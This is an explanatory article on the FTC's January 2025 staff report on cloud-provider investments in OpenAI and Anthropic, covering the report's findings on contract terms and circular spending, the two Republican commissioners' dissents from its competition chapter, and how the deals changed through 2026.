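# The FTC commissioners' separate statements on the January 2025 AI partnerships report

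## What did the FTC study, and how did the commissioners vote?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US government agency whose stated missions are protecting competition and protecting consumers. On 17 January 2025 it released *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study by its Office of Technology. The study examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are cloud providers, which rent out computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are artificial intelligence (AI) developers, which need a great deal of that power to train and run their models. The cloud providers had invested billions of dollars in the two developers, which were due to spend much of that money on the providers' cloud services.

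All five FTC commissioners voted to release the staff report. Two of them, the Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, also published separate two-page statements headed "concurring and dissenting". They welcomed the facts that staff had gathered but rejected Section 5 of the report, which discusses how the partnerships might affect competition. That section is unrelated to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. Ferguson became the agency's chairman on 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

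Whether the two commissioners' objections are sound depends a good deal on what kind of document the staff report is and what evidence staff had when they wrote it.

### The agency and its power to ask questions

Under the U.S. Code, the FTC has five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. According to an FTC chart of past members, the president also chooses one of the five as chairman, who runs the agency's administration. A new president can therefore change the chairman on the first day, but the majority normally shifts only when a seat becomes vacant.

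In mid-January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners, Lina Khan (the chair), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and two Republicans, Ferguson and Holyoak. A week after the report came out, *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, already called Ferguson chair but noted that he and Holyoak would be in the majority only once the Senate confirmed another Republican. Trump later fired the Democratic commissioners. When the FTC's members testified before a Senate committee in April 2026, the witnesses were Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

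The FTC conducted the partnerships study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require a company to file reports or written answers to specific questions, under oath if the Commission wishes. These can cover the company's organization, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The Commission can issue a 6(b) order without suspecting a violation of the law, whereas it uses most of its investigative tools, such as subpoenas and similar demands, to look into a possible violation. Section 6(b) exempts banks, federal credit unions and some common carriers, but has no exemption for technology companies.

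The orders are still compulsory. According to an FTC (2025) memo on the agency's powers, a company may first petition the Commission to narrow or quash an order. If the company still fails to comply, the Commission sends a notice of default, and after a thirty-day grace period the company owes a penalty for each further day it does not comply. The Commission can also ask a federal court to enforce the order. Although the statute refers to reports and answers, FTC staff also use 6(b) orders to obtain internal documents, and in the partnerships study they asked mostly for documents.

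A 6(b) study can't establish that anyone broke the law. To establish a violation, the Commission must have "reason to believe" that one is under way or has occurred, and must then bring a complaint before an administrative judge or go to court, where the company can defend itself. But the FTC said when it launched the partnerships study that findings from such orders can inform later Commission actions, and nothing in the memo suggests that officials must disregard what they have read.

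An older study gives an idea of the reports the FTC usually produces. In 2020, under the Republican chairman Joe Simons, the FTC ordered five large technology companies to list acquisitions that they had not had to report in advance to the antitrust agencies. The resulting report, which the Commission released by a 5-0 vote in 2021 under Khan, was a census of 616 such transactions over about a decade, and its conclusions are mostly tallies. The AI study, by contrast, covered three partnerships, and FTC staff had to work from contracts and memos.

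Section 6(f) of the Act lets the Commission publish what it learns when that serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. FTC staff therefore merged or anonymized what the companies had told them. For example, they quoted a cloud provider's internal document on how a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining AI models, but blacked out the partner's name. The study covered three cloud providers, and readers can't tell which one the document came from. Staff also warned in a footnote that not every contract term they listed applies to every partnership, so a sentence about "the partnerships" may describe only one or two of them. Outsiders have no way to check.

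### Five companies, five requests

The study grew out of a year of public consultation. According to a post on the FTC technology blog, the agency asked for comments on cloud computing in March 2023 and held a panel on it that May, and people at these and later events raised concerns about ties between cloud providers and AI developers. At an FTC summit on AI in January 2024, a reporter said one start-up was worried because it had raised money on an idea that OpenAI, with $13 billion in funding, was now pursuing too.

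The Commission announced the orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on the day of that summit, 25 January 2024. Khan presented the study as a question about competition. She told the audience that the agency was "scrutinizing whether these ties enable dominant firms to exert undue influence", O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*.

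The commission voted 3-0 to begin the study, with two of its five seats empty. Ferguson and Holyoak joined later in 2024, so they had no part in the vote or in choosing the study's scope. The Technology Policy Institute's *Fireside Chat with the New FTC Commissioners* (2024) still presented them as newcomers that autumn.

Staff said they chose these three partnerships as the largest of their kind, based on public reports. By January 2025, the publicly reported investments had reached $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. Press coverage and company announcements had disclosed these sums, but staff wanted to fill gaps in what was known about what each side received in exchange and how the deals might affect the market. Staff did not choose the three as a sample of AI partnerships in general and cautioned against reading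 the results that way.

Each company received the same five requests, which the order calls specifications. Shortened, they asked for:

1. the agreements themselves, including term sheets and side letters, with an explanation of every strategic reason for the deal that the company had considered;
2. documents showing how far the company dealt with and influenced its partner, for example over product launches, prices, hiring, regular meetings or board seats;
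3. every analysis by or for senior management of the deal's effects, including effects on competition, on other companies and on the company's own market position;
4. senior management's documents since the start of 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and limits on the partner's freedom to set prices or terms, on competitive conditions in cloud computing and generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like), and on the company's willingness to supply others;
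5. anything the company had already given to other governments, foreign ones included, in related inquiries.

The third and fourth requests bear directly on competition, so Section 5 of the report was within the study's scope. But the FTC sent orders only to parties to the deals. It sent none to the rival AI developers, smaller cloud providers or business customers that would suffer if the partnerships did shut others out. Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wanted from a deal and expected to happen, but much weaker evidence of what then happened to its competitors. Staff filled in some of this from press reports and earlier public comments, but they had no compelled evidence from companies outside the deals.

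The companies had 45 days to respond but kept supplying information through September 2024, when staff closed the confidential record. Staff also used public information up to January 2025. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, doubling the amount it had put in, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its main partner for training models. The report's account of this comes from Amazon's announcement, not the confidential record.

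The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law and found that it lacked jurisdiction over all of them. It closed the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' share of the market fell below the legal thresholds, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It closed the Google case that November because it found that Google did not have "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest degree of control that counts, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. On 5 March 2025, after the FTC report, the CMA decided the Microsoft case, finding that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. The CMA added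 that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns.

### Five votes for publication, two dissents from a chapter

In its announcement of 17 January 2025, the FTC said the commissioners had voted 5-0 "to allow staff to issue the report". They approved its publication but did not adopt its contents as their own. According to a disclaimer on the title page, the views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the Commission or any commissioner, and the report does not assess whether anyone acted illegally. Staff added in the executive summary that they had not carried out a formal legal or economic analysis. Squire Patton Boggs told its readers that these qualifications limit the report's use as a basis for enforcement. The report does not require any company to change anything, and the Commission would have to build a separate case to challenge any of the partnerships.

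The commissioners voted on whether staff could issue the report as a whole, so a commissioner who objected to one part could vote yes and dissent from that part in writing. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, approved publication because Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". He dissented from the inclusion of Section 5, which he regarded as speculation that such a quick and narrow study could not support. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, concurred in part and dissented from the same section. Each joined the other's statement. Staff issued the report with Section 5 included, and the three Democrats could have released it even if Ferguson and Holyoak had both voted no.

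The two Republicans' yes votes on the AI report deserve to be taken at face value, since their other votes suggest they would have voted no if they had objected, even knowing they would lose. On the same day, the Commission released early findings from a different 6(b) study, on companies that use personal data to set individual prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, opposed publishing those findings at all. He accused the "outgoing Democratic majority" of rushing them out to get one more press release before Trump took office. Holyoak had also dissented in July 2024 from a 6(b) report on pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that administer prescription drug coverage, and her statement on the AI partnerships explained why she was voting differently this time.

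Ferguson, however, seemed to hold the Commission responsible for whatever it releases, even with a disclaimer, since he wrote that "the Commission" should not have published speculation about the future. He has a point, because in the press release Khan called the document "the FTC's report" and said it showed how big technology firms' partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Staff had been more careful, writing that the partnerships "could" have such effects and that a full analysis was beyond their scope. Anyone who read only the release would have thought the chapter gave the agency's view.

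In the same release, the FTC announced that Khan "will be issuing a statement" of her own, but she appears never to have done so. In December 2025 the FTC's website still carried the announcement in the future tense, and her only traceable comment on the finished report is the short quotation in the release. A statement may still exist in the agency's files. The release contains no mention of a statement by Slaughter or Bedoya. Judging by the public record, only the two commissioners who objected to part of the report wrote about it at any length, and none of the three Democrats published a reasoned defence of Section 5.

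## What did the report find about the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic?

Section 4 of the report contains the facts that Ferguson and Holyoak welcomed. In that section, FTC staff describe the terms of the three deals, starting with what the cloud providers received for their investments. Almost every dollar figure comes from newspapers and company announcements. The documents that the FTC compelled the companies to produce added contract clauses and executives' private reasons for the deals.

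### Shares, revenue and a possible takeover

The press had already reported how much the cloud providers had invested, but what they owned in return was less clear. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly capped the profit it would pay Microsoft at $92 billion, nearly seven times Microsoft's investment. FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

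Journalists had also reported that all three cloud providers took a share of their partner's revenue, including revenue from the developer's own API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A provider with this right gets paid whenever customers pay, even if the developer never makes a profit. Staff confirmed from internal documents that more than one partnership included revenue sharing, but blacked out how it worked, so the public version gives no rates.

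Staff also found that some of the companies had recognized that a cloud provider might one day buy its partner. They quoted one company's document on this but redacted the quotation. Other companies were less receptive to the idea. This is weak evidence of a plan to buy, since any company with billions of dollars in a start-up has probably thought about buying the rest of it, and the published text mentions no offer or contractual right to buy.

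### How much say the cloud providers had

The cloud providers had little formal control over OpenAI and Anthropic. Holders of non-voting shares generally can't vote on directors, and board observers attend meetings but can't vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024, although a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. The investor Reid Hoffman had also sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. These details were already public when the report came out.

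FTC staff learned of other rights from documents the companies were compelled to produce. At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. One gave the provider input on a subject that staff redacted, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions, which allows time to object or prepare but doesn't let the provider stop the decision. Staff cautioned that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

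At least one partnership clearly limited the developer's choices by requiring it to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it offered through its own API. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a much better model on its own service to attract customers. Internally, one cloud provider described getting models and updates at the same time as its "core ask" on parity, and it had also asked for equal features, pricing and marketing. Multiple partnerships also restricted how far developers could share the deal's benefits with other cloud providers or companies.

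Staff had good evidence that some cloud providers could affect when and where a developer sold its models. They had much weaker evidence that these providers could decide what a developer built or how it tested a model before release, and they gave no public example of a provider overruling its partner. The British regulator also did not find that Google or Microsoft controlled its partner. But a developer that gets most of its computing power from one company may go along with that company's wishes even when no clause obliges it to, which would be hard to detect from a contract.

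### Circular spending

The developers promised to buy cloud services from their investors. FTC staff called this circular spending because part of the investment returns to the investor as payment for computing. According to the report's public figures, Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. Staff could cite only "billions" for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

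Anthropic committed to spend at least as much on Amazon's cloud services as Amazon's first investment of $4 billion. Amazon could therefore expect to receive the whole amount back as cloud revenue and still keep its stake in Anthropic. Staff did not state a period for the commitment, but $4 billion spread over five years would average $0.8 billion a year.

Those sales are not all profit, since Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. If it cost Amazon 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing, it would spend $2.4 billion serving Anthropic. That would be its net outlay for a stake that nominally cost $4 billion, so it would lose less than $4 billion if Anthropic failed. Staff wrote more generally that cloud providers may have used circular spending to reduce their potential losses.

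But the example assumes that Amazon would otherwise have left the machines idle. If another customer would have paid full price for the same capacity, Amazon loses that revenue by serving Anthropic, and the stake is not cheap. One provider wrote in internal documents that if its partner could not raise or earn enough money, the provider could still recover what it had spent on equipment, and could resell the capacity or use it internally. Staff quoted this to show how little the provider stood to lose. It also suggests that the provider expected other demand for the machines, which would make the commitment less of a bargain than the example implies.

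Anthropic committed to spend at least $0.45 billion more with Google than the $2.55 billion Google invested. Anthropic would have to cover that difference from its sales or from other investors, so Google would not simply be getting its own money back. The calculation is incomplete for Amazon's full $8 billion investment because staff's figure left out any spending that Anthropic promised in return for the second $4 billion.

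FTC staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although at least one company had said publicly that they were unconnected and that different teams had handled them. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. This is convincing evidence of a motive, but it doesn't prove that the provider would have refused to invest without the commitment.

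### Computing, models, people and data

Developers received discounts on computing, some much larger than certain discounts the cloud providers advertised. FTC staff noted that Google publicly offered about 56% off some specialized AI hardware to customers who committed for three years. But large customers often negotiate better prices in private, and because staff had not asked about those prices, they could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic got special treatment or the usual terms for very big buyers. Microsoft also announced in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI.

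In return, multiple partnerships gave the cloud providers access to models, training methods or source code that they could use in their own AI work, and some included a right to test or commercialize them. One provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in a November 2023 interview that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Documents that the FTC compelled the companies to produce showed that Microsoft was not the only provider with such access.

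At least one partnership provided for exchanges of employees, who might spend most of their working time with the other company. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. Much of the skill in training a large model is hard to write down, so a provider that received only a copy of the model might not learn how to build the next one. In turn, the providers' engineers met regularly with the developers to fix technical problems, a level of support that might cost an ordinary customer extra.

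At least one provider could also see its partner's business figures, including its number of customers and weekly changes in revenue. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. A cloud provider would not normally know how well a customer's products were selling elsewhere. One provider valued its partnership partly for insight into how much computing AI would need several years ahead, which would help it plan data centers.

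Training data could pass both ways between cloud providers and AI developers. At least one cloud provider had access to text or other output from its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, data from its partner's products. Staff described mostly plans and did not say how much data the companies had exchanged.

The cloud providers also design AI chips, and they wanted feedback from developers who would push those chips to their limits. Anthropic had already announced that it was working with Amazon on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chip, and OpenAI had said it helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip. According to the documents, one participant estimated that joint design had improved performance for the price. At least one provider also wanted to make sure a major developer did not train its models only on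 a competitor's chips.

Some of these terms also served the developers, who wanted to reach business customers through their partners' cloud platforms, where companies already bought software. One developer intended to prioritize sales there over sales through its own service. The providers could offer well-known models to cloud customers and build them into products such as Microsoft's search engine.

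### What the redactions hide

FTC staff blacked out company names, contract terms and whole quotations, and their footnotes often cite only a "Respondent Document Submission". Few of the internal documents are dated, so some may describe early hopes that the companies later abandoned.

The report covers three partnerships, so the phrase "at least one partnership" can mean anywhere from one to all three of them. Staff used it for the parity clause, the advance notice and the exchange of employees. A single partnership may have had all three terms, or each partnership may have had one. Someone reading Section 4 straight through could easily imagine a typical deal with every term in it, but such a deal may not exist.

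"Multiple partnerships" must mean at least two of the three, and only one involved OpenAI, so any term that staff found in multiple partnerships must appear in at least one of Anthropic's. This applies to revenue sharing, the restrictions on sharing benefits with others, and the cloud providers' access to core technology. It's still impossible to tell whether the partner was Amazon or Google.

Because of these gaps, the findings are much stronger evidence that certain practices existed than that they were common or that any one provider had strong influence over its partner. This affects the report's later discussion of competition, which depends on how the terms work together.

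### The terms since September 2024

The companies have rewritten most of the main terms since staff stopped collecting documents. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks) alone or with other partners. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, but any resulting API products had to stay on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture of OpenAI's models and to their weights, the numbers that determine a model's output.

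Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement again in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. This launch provision resembles terms that FTC staff found in at least one partnership.

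Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments, according to its annual filing, as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That is well above the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had reportedly invested by the time of the FTC report. In the quarter after June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue, according to its next filing, as reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026).

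Amazon and Google have put far more into Anthropic since the report. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had added $5 billion to its first $8 billion and committed up to $20 billion more. By October, Amazon's quarterly filing listed $18 billion invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google's parent company has pledged up to $40 billion, depending on milestones, the news site Catenaa reported. Microsoft has also become an investor in Anthropic, promising up to $5 billion in November 2025.

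The best source on Anthropic's side is its S-1, the document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it in October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In 2025, FTC staff had to rely on a magazine article to report that Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, that has no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%,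 according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes it can exchange for more shares, which would bring its stake to 23.8%. Amazon and Google have large financial interests but almost no formal voting power, which supports the view that any influence they have over Anthropic comes mostly from contracts and computing.

Anthropic also disclosed the minimum amounts it must spend on cloud services. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) uses the latest figures, from an amended version of the filing. Anthropic must pay these amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only as the providers deliver it.

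| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Cloud commitment reported by January 2025 | Cloud commitment reported in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | A further $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

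The commitment to Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested and runs until April 2036, averaging roughly $11 billion a year. Even if Google invests its full $40 billion, that would cover only a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Most of the money must therefore come from customers, lenders and other investors. Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The term "circular spending" describes these contracts less well than it described a $4 billion investment followed by a $4 billion commitment. They look more like very large but ordinary purchases from suppliers that also own shares in Anthropic.

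Anthropic no longer depends only on its two original investors, Amazon and Google, for computing. It has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amazon and Google account for about a quarter of its total computing commitments, which came to $895.4 billion, including those to chip companies and other suppliers.

The filing also gives some information about revenue sharing, where FTC staff had redacted the details. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic pays each of the three big cloud providers a fee on sales it makes through them. Those sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Only the agency and the companies can see the redacted text, so this may or may not be the arrangement that staff had in mind.

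Anthropic has also redacted many contract details, which securities rules allow when a company treats the details as confidential and they are not material to investors. For example, it published financing agreements with Amazon and Google but removed the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the kinds of contract among the 33 exhibits. They include office leases and a chip lease, but no agreement for cloud services or for selling Claude through a cloud platform, where a parity clause would normally appear. Nearly two years after the FTC report, the public still doesn't know which developer had to give its partner's cloud parity with its own service, or whether it still has to.

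## Why did Ferguson and Holyoak reject the report's section on competition?

In Section 5 of the report, FTC staff considered how the contract terms described in Section 4 might affect competition. They were concerned that the partnerships could leave other AI developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, could make it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers, and gave the providers sensitive information about their partners. Ferguson told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Whether that was good advice depends partly on the evidence for each concern, which varies a lot.

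### Computing power and talent

A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer also sells computing power to that developer's rivals. If it also takes a share of the developer's revenue, it has a reason to serve the rivals badly or not at all. FTC staff wrote that a provider "might consider limiting" access for developers other than its partner. They added that if a large developer has promised its spending to one provider, other cloud providers can't win its business and may then grow too slowly to supply anyone at scale.

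Staff had a 2023 internal document in which one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growning number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity on GPUs, the chips most developers use to train models, but couldn't commit to long-term deals. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, which encouraged hoarding. In late 2023 AI developers reported waiting months to rent chips from the major clouds.

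These documents are good evidence of a shortage but much weaker evidence that the partnerships caused it. Demand for the same chips was high everywhere, and Microsoft and Amazon were still telling investors in 2024 that they didn't have enough capacity. A provider with no stake in any developer would probably also have preferred customers who signed long contracts. The published text doesn't identify the large customers as OpenAI or Anthropic, and staff didn't know whether the provider could serve start-ups better than it could in 2023. The partnerships tied up a lot of scarce capacity, so they probably crowded out some smaller customers. But staff published no example of a provider turning a developer away because it competed with the provider's partner.

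The report has less evidence on talent. Staff called it an "open question" whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineers in a few firms. Their main examples were 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the heads of the start-ups Inflection, Character.ai and Adept. None of these deals was part of the partnerships staff studied.

### The cost of leaving a cloud provider

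Some switching costs come from contracts. In this chapter, FTC staff cited press reports that Anthropic had five years to spend the $4 billion it first committed to Amazon, a period they had left out of Section 4. Staff suggested that a developer might accept a longer commitment when computing power comes packaged with investment than when it buys computing power alone. The developer might also have to stay with the provider to get further investment, and could face fees for moving its data out.

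A developer that relies on Amazon's or Google's own AI chips would also have to rewrite some of its code to switch to another cloud. Each company rents out its chips only through its own cloud, and software written for one type of chip often doesn't work on another.

Staff's only example of how long a move can take was OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services there, and staff wrote that it still seemed to be moving them 17 months later. They based this on a single change to the public code for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. A programmer had labeled the change "move to azure" in December 2020. A company might well leave an old public project until last, so the date is poor evidence of how long the important systems took to move, and it doesn't show what the move cost.

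Anthropic also had commitments to both Amazon and Google during the study, so a partnership didn't always prevent a developer from using a second provider. Both developers have added suppliers since. But adding a supplier is easier than leaving one, and Anthropic is now committed to spending more than $230 billion with Amazon and Google. These developments support staff's suggestion that the contracts could turn developers into long-term customers more than they support the worry about exclusivity.

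### What the providers could learn

The three cloud providers build AI models themselves, so they compete with their partners. A provider that knows how its partner trains models and which products sell best could use this to decide what to build. Providers also run platforms where customers choose among many companies' models, and they can see which ones customers use. Microsoft said in 2024 that its platform had nearly 1,700 models, so it could gather information on many models besides OpenAI's.

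FTC staff found that at least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used the results in business decisions. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. In another internal document, a respondent described a risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

Staff published only the word "cloning" from that passage, so outsiders can't tell which company wrote it or whether the writer had a real incident in mind. Even so, this concern has the best support of the three, because the documents show that at least one provider regularly received sensitive information.

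It's less clear that this would harm competition. If a provider learns enough from its partner to sell a good model of its own, customers gain another choice, at least at first. They could be worse off later if developers who expected to be copied spent less on research, or if the provider drove its partner out of the market. Staff had no evidence that either had happened, and wrote that the significance of these information advantages "may require further evaluation".

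### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson argued that the study was too limited to support sweeping claims about where AI is heading, "or even about the partnerships themselves". It had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships between five companies. He accepted that this may have been the right approach, since AI was changing quickly and staff had to work fast for the report to be relevant. He added that staff had acknowledged the study's limits by hedging throughout the chapter on competition and writing that the partnerships' impact on competition was beyond the report's scope. He concluded that the Commission should not have published speculation about the future.

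Holyoak dissented from the same chapter but offered no separate argument against it. She wrote that she shared Ferguson's concerns and did not agree with all of the report's "contents or implications".

The argument is weak at its last step, because a study that is too limited to answer a question can still be a good reason to ask it. Staff called the chapter "Areas to Watch" and wrote that it covered matters that may deserve further consideration. In a blog post the same day, FTC staff listed questions they had not answered, such as how the providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. Careful writers hedge when their evidence is incomplete, but Ferguson treated the hedging as an admission that the chapter should not be there.

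His argument also depends on people treating a government agency's list of possible harms as findings. There is good evidence that they do. In her comment for the FTC press release, Khan dropped the staff's "could" and "might", along with their warning not to generalize from three deals. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) attributed the concerns to the agency itself in its headline, and didn't mention the staff's disclaimers or the two dissents.

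But leaving out Section 5 of the report would not have prevented this coverage. Bloomberg also highlighted circular spending and the possibility that the providers might take over their partners. Staff had covered both in Section 4, which Ferguson did not object to. A more careful press release would have helped more than a shorter report.

### Was the study too narrow or too quick?

Ferguson is right that the study was too narrow to show how the partnerships affected competition, since only the five partner companies had to supply evidence. FTC staff wrote that anyone assessing the effects would need information from other companies. Another year spent studying the same five would not have provided it.

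The objection to the study's speed is weaker. Staff wrote that they wanted to help the agency evaluate these partnerships "now, and not years after the fact". According to Covington's *Federal Trade Commission Asserts Significant Anticompetitive Harms in Interim Staff Report* (2024), FTC staff had spent two years studying pharmacy benefit managers when they released a first interim report in July 2024. If the AI study had taken as long, staff would have reported in early 2026, after Microsoft and OpenAI had rewritten their main agreement.

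Ferguson also went too far in ruling out conclusions "about the partnerships themselves". Staff had read the contracts and many internal documents, and Ferguson welcomed what they had learned. He presumably meant conclusions about the partnerships' effect on competition. But a reader who followed his advice to skip the chapter would miss its evidence as well as its forecasts, including the note about start-ups, the complaint about hoarding and the warning about "cloning". Staff could have avoided much of the dispute by putting those documents in Section 4 and leaving out most of the speculation around them.

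The two commissioners did not keep to Ferguson's standard themselves. In a statement that Ferguson joined, Holyoak wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products and markets. This is a broad conclusion about the industry, drawn from the same three partnerships, and it's firmer than most of what staff wrote in the disputed chapter. Holyoak also proposed a free speech topic for future study, which is much like another area to watch.

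A better objection, which neither commissioner made, is that staff discussed possible harms at length but hardly mentioned possible benefits. Microsoft had been promoting the benefits since the study began. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that partnerships were one way to compete with "players who are vertically integrated", according to Fortune (2024). He meant companies that, like Google, own every stage of the business, from data centers to finished products. OpenAI might not have been able to challenge Google without Microsoft's money and computing power. A partnership can create one strong competitor while making it harder for smaller ones to compete, and a fair forecast would have to consider both effects. Staff noted in passing that partnerships can be preferable to mergers, but they didn't apply the point to these deals.

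### Did staff find nothing?

Some critics dismissed the whole report. Paul Steidler's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued that the FTC had found nothing. Steidler thought staff seemed to want to distance themselves from Khan, and compared her to a prosecutor whose indictment makes the front page while the acquittal gets little coverage. He saw signs of healthy competition in Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 and in the $178 billion in venture capital that US companies raised in 2024.

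Steidler is correct that staff found no violation, but a 6(b) study can't establish whether a company broke the law. The study also wasn't about collusion, which normally means a secret agreement between competitors. His evidence doesn't address staff's main worry, because companies can compete fiercely to sell AI models while most of them depend on the same few cloud providers. Ferguson and Holyoak evidently didn't think the report was empty, since both praised the information in it.

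Antitrust lawyers took a middle view. Weber and Levesque (2025), in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, noted that staff had not defined a market or used the word "monopoly", but still considered the report a useful resource. Squire Patton Boggs wrote that the report's three concerns largely matched those that the European Commission and the UK's CMA had raised in their own inquiries. The overlap makes it harder to dismiss the concerns as an invention of Khan's FTC, but it isn't independent proof, because regulators read each other's work and often rely on the same public information.

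OpenAI, one of the partners, also seems to have thought a complaint was possible. Weber and Levesque recount a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. The two companies were negotiating the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and the executives saw the accusation as a way to apply pressure. A threat made as a bargaining tactic is weak evidence of actual harm, but it would have been useless if nobody could take it seriously.

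### Two complaints about timing

In his statement on the AI report, Ferguson objected that the study had been quick. Neither he nor Holyoak complained there that the FTC had published the report three days before Trump's inauguration. They made a different complaint about timing that January, but it was not about this report.

They made that complaint about other work, including the early findings of the FTC's study of surveillance pricing, the practice of setting prices individually. Both had opposed releasing the findings, which the FTC published by a 3-2 vote while the study was "still ongoing" and which gave only hypothetical examples. Ferguson objected to "a nakedly political deadline" and warned that companies might cooperate less with future studies if they feared the agency would publish damaging information before they had supplied all their data. Within days of becoming chairman,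 he closed the public comment period on the findings, which was due to run until 17 April, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025).

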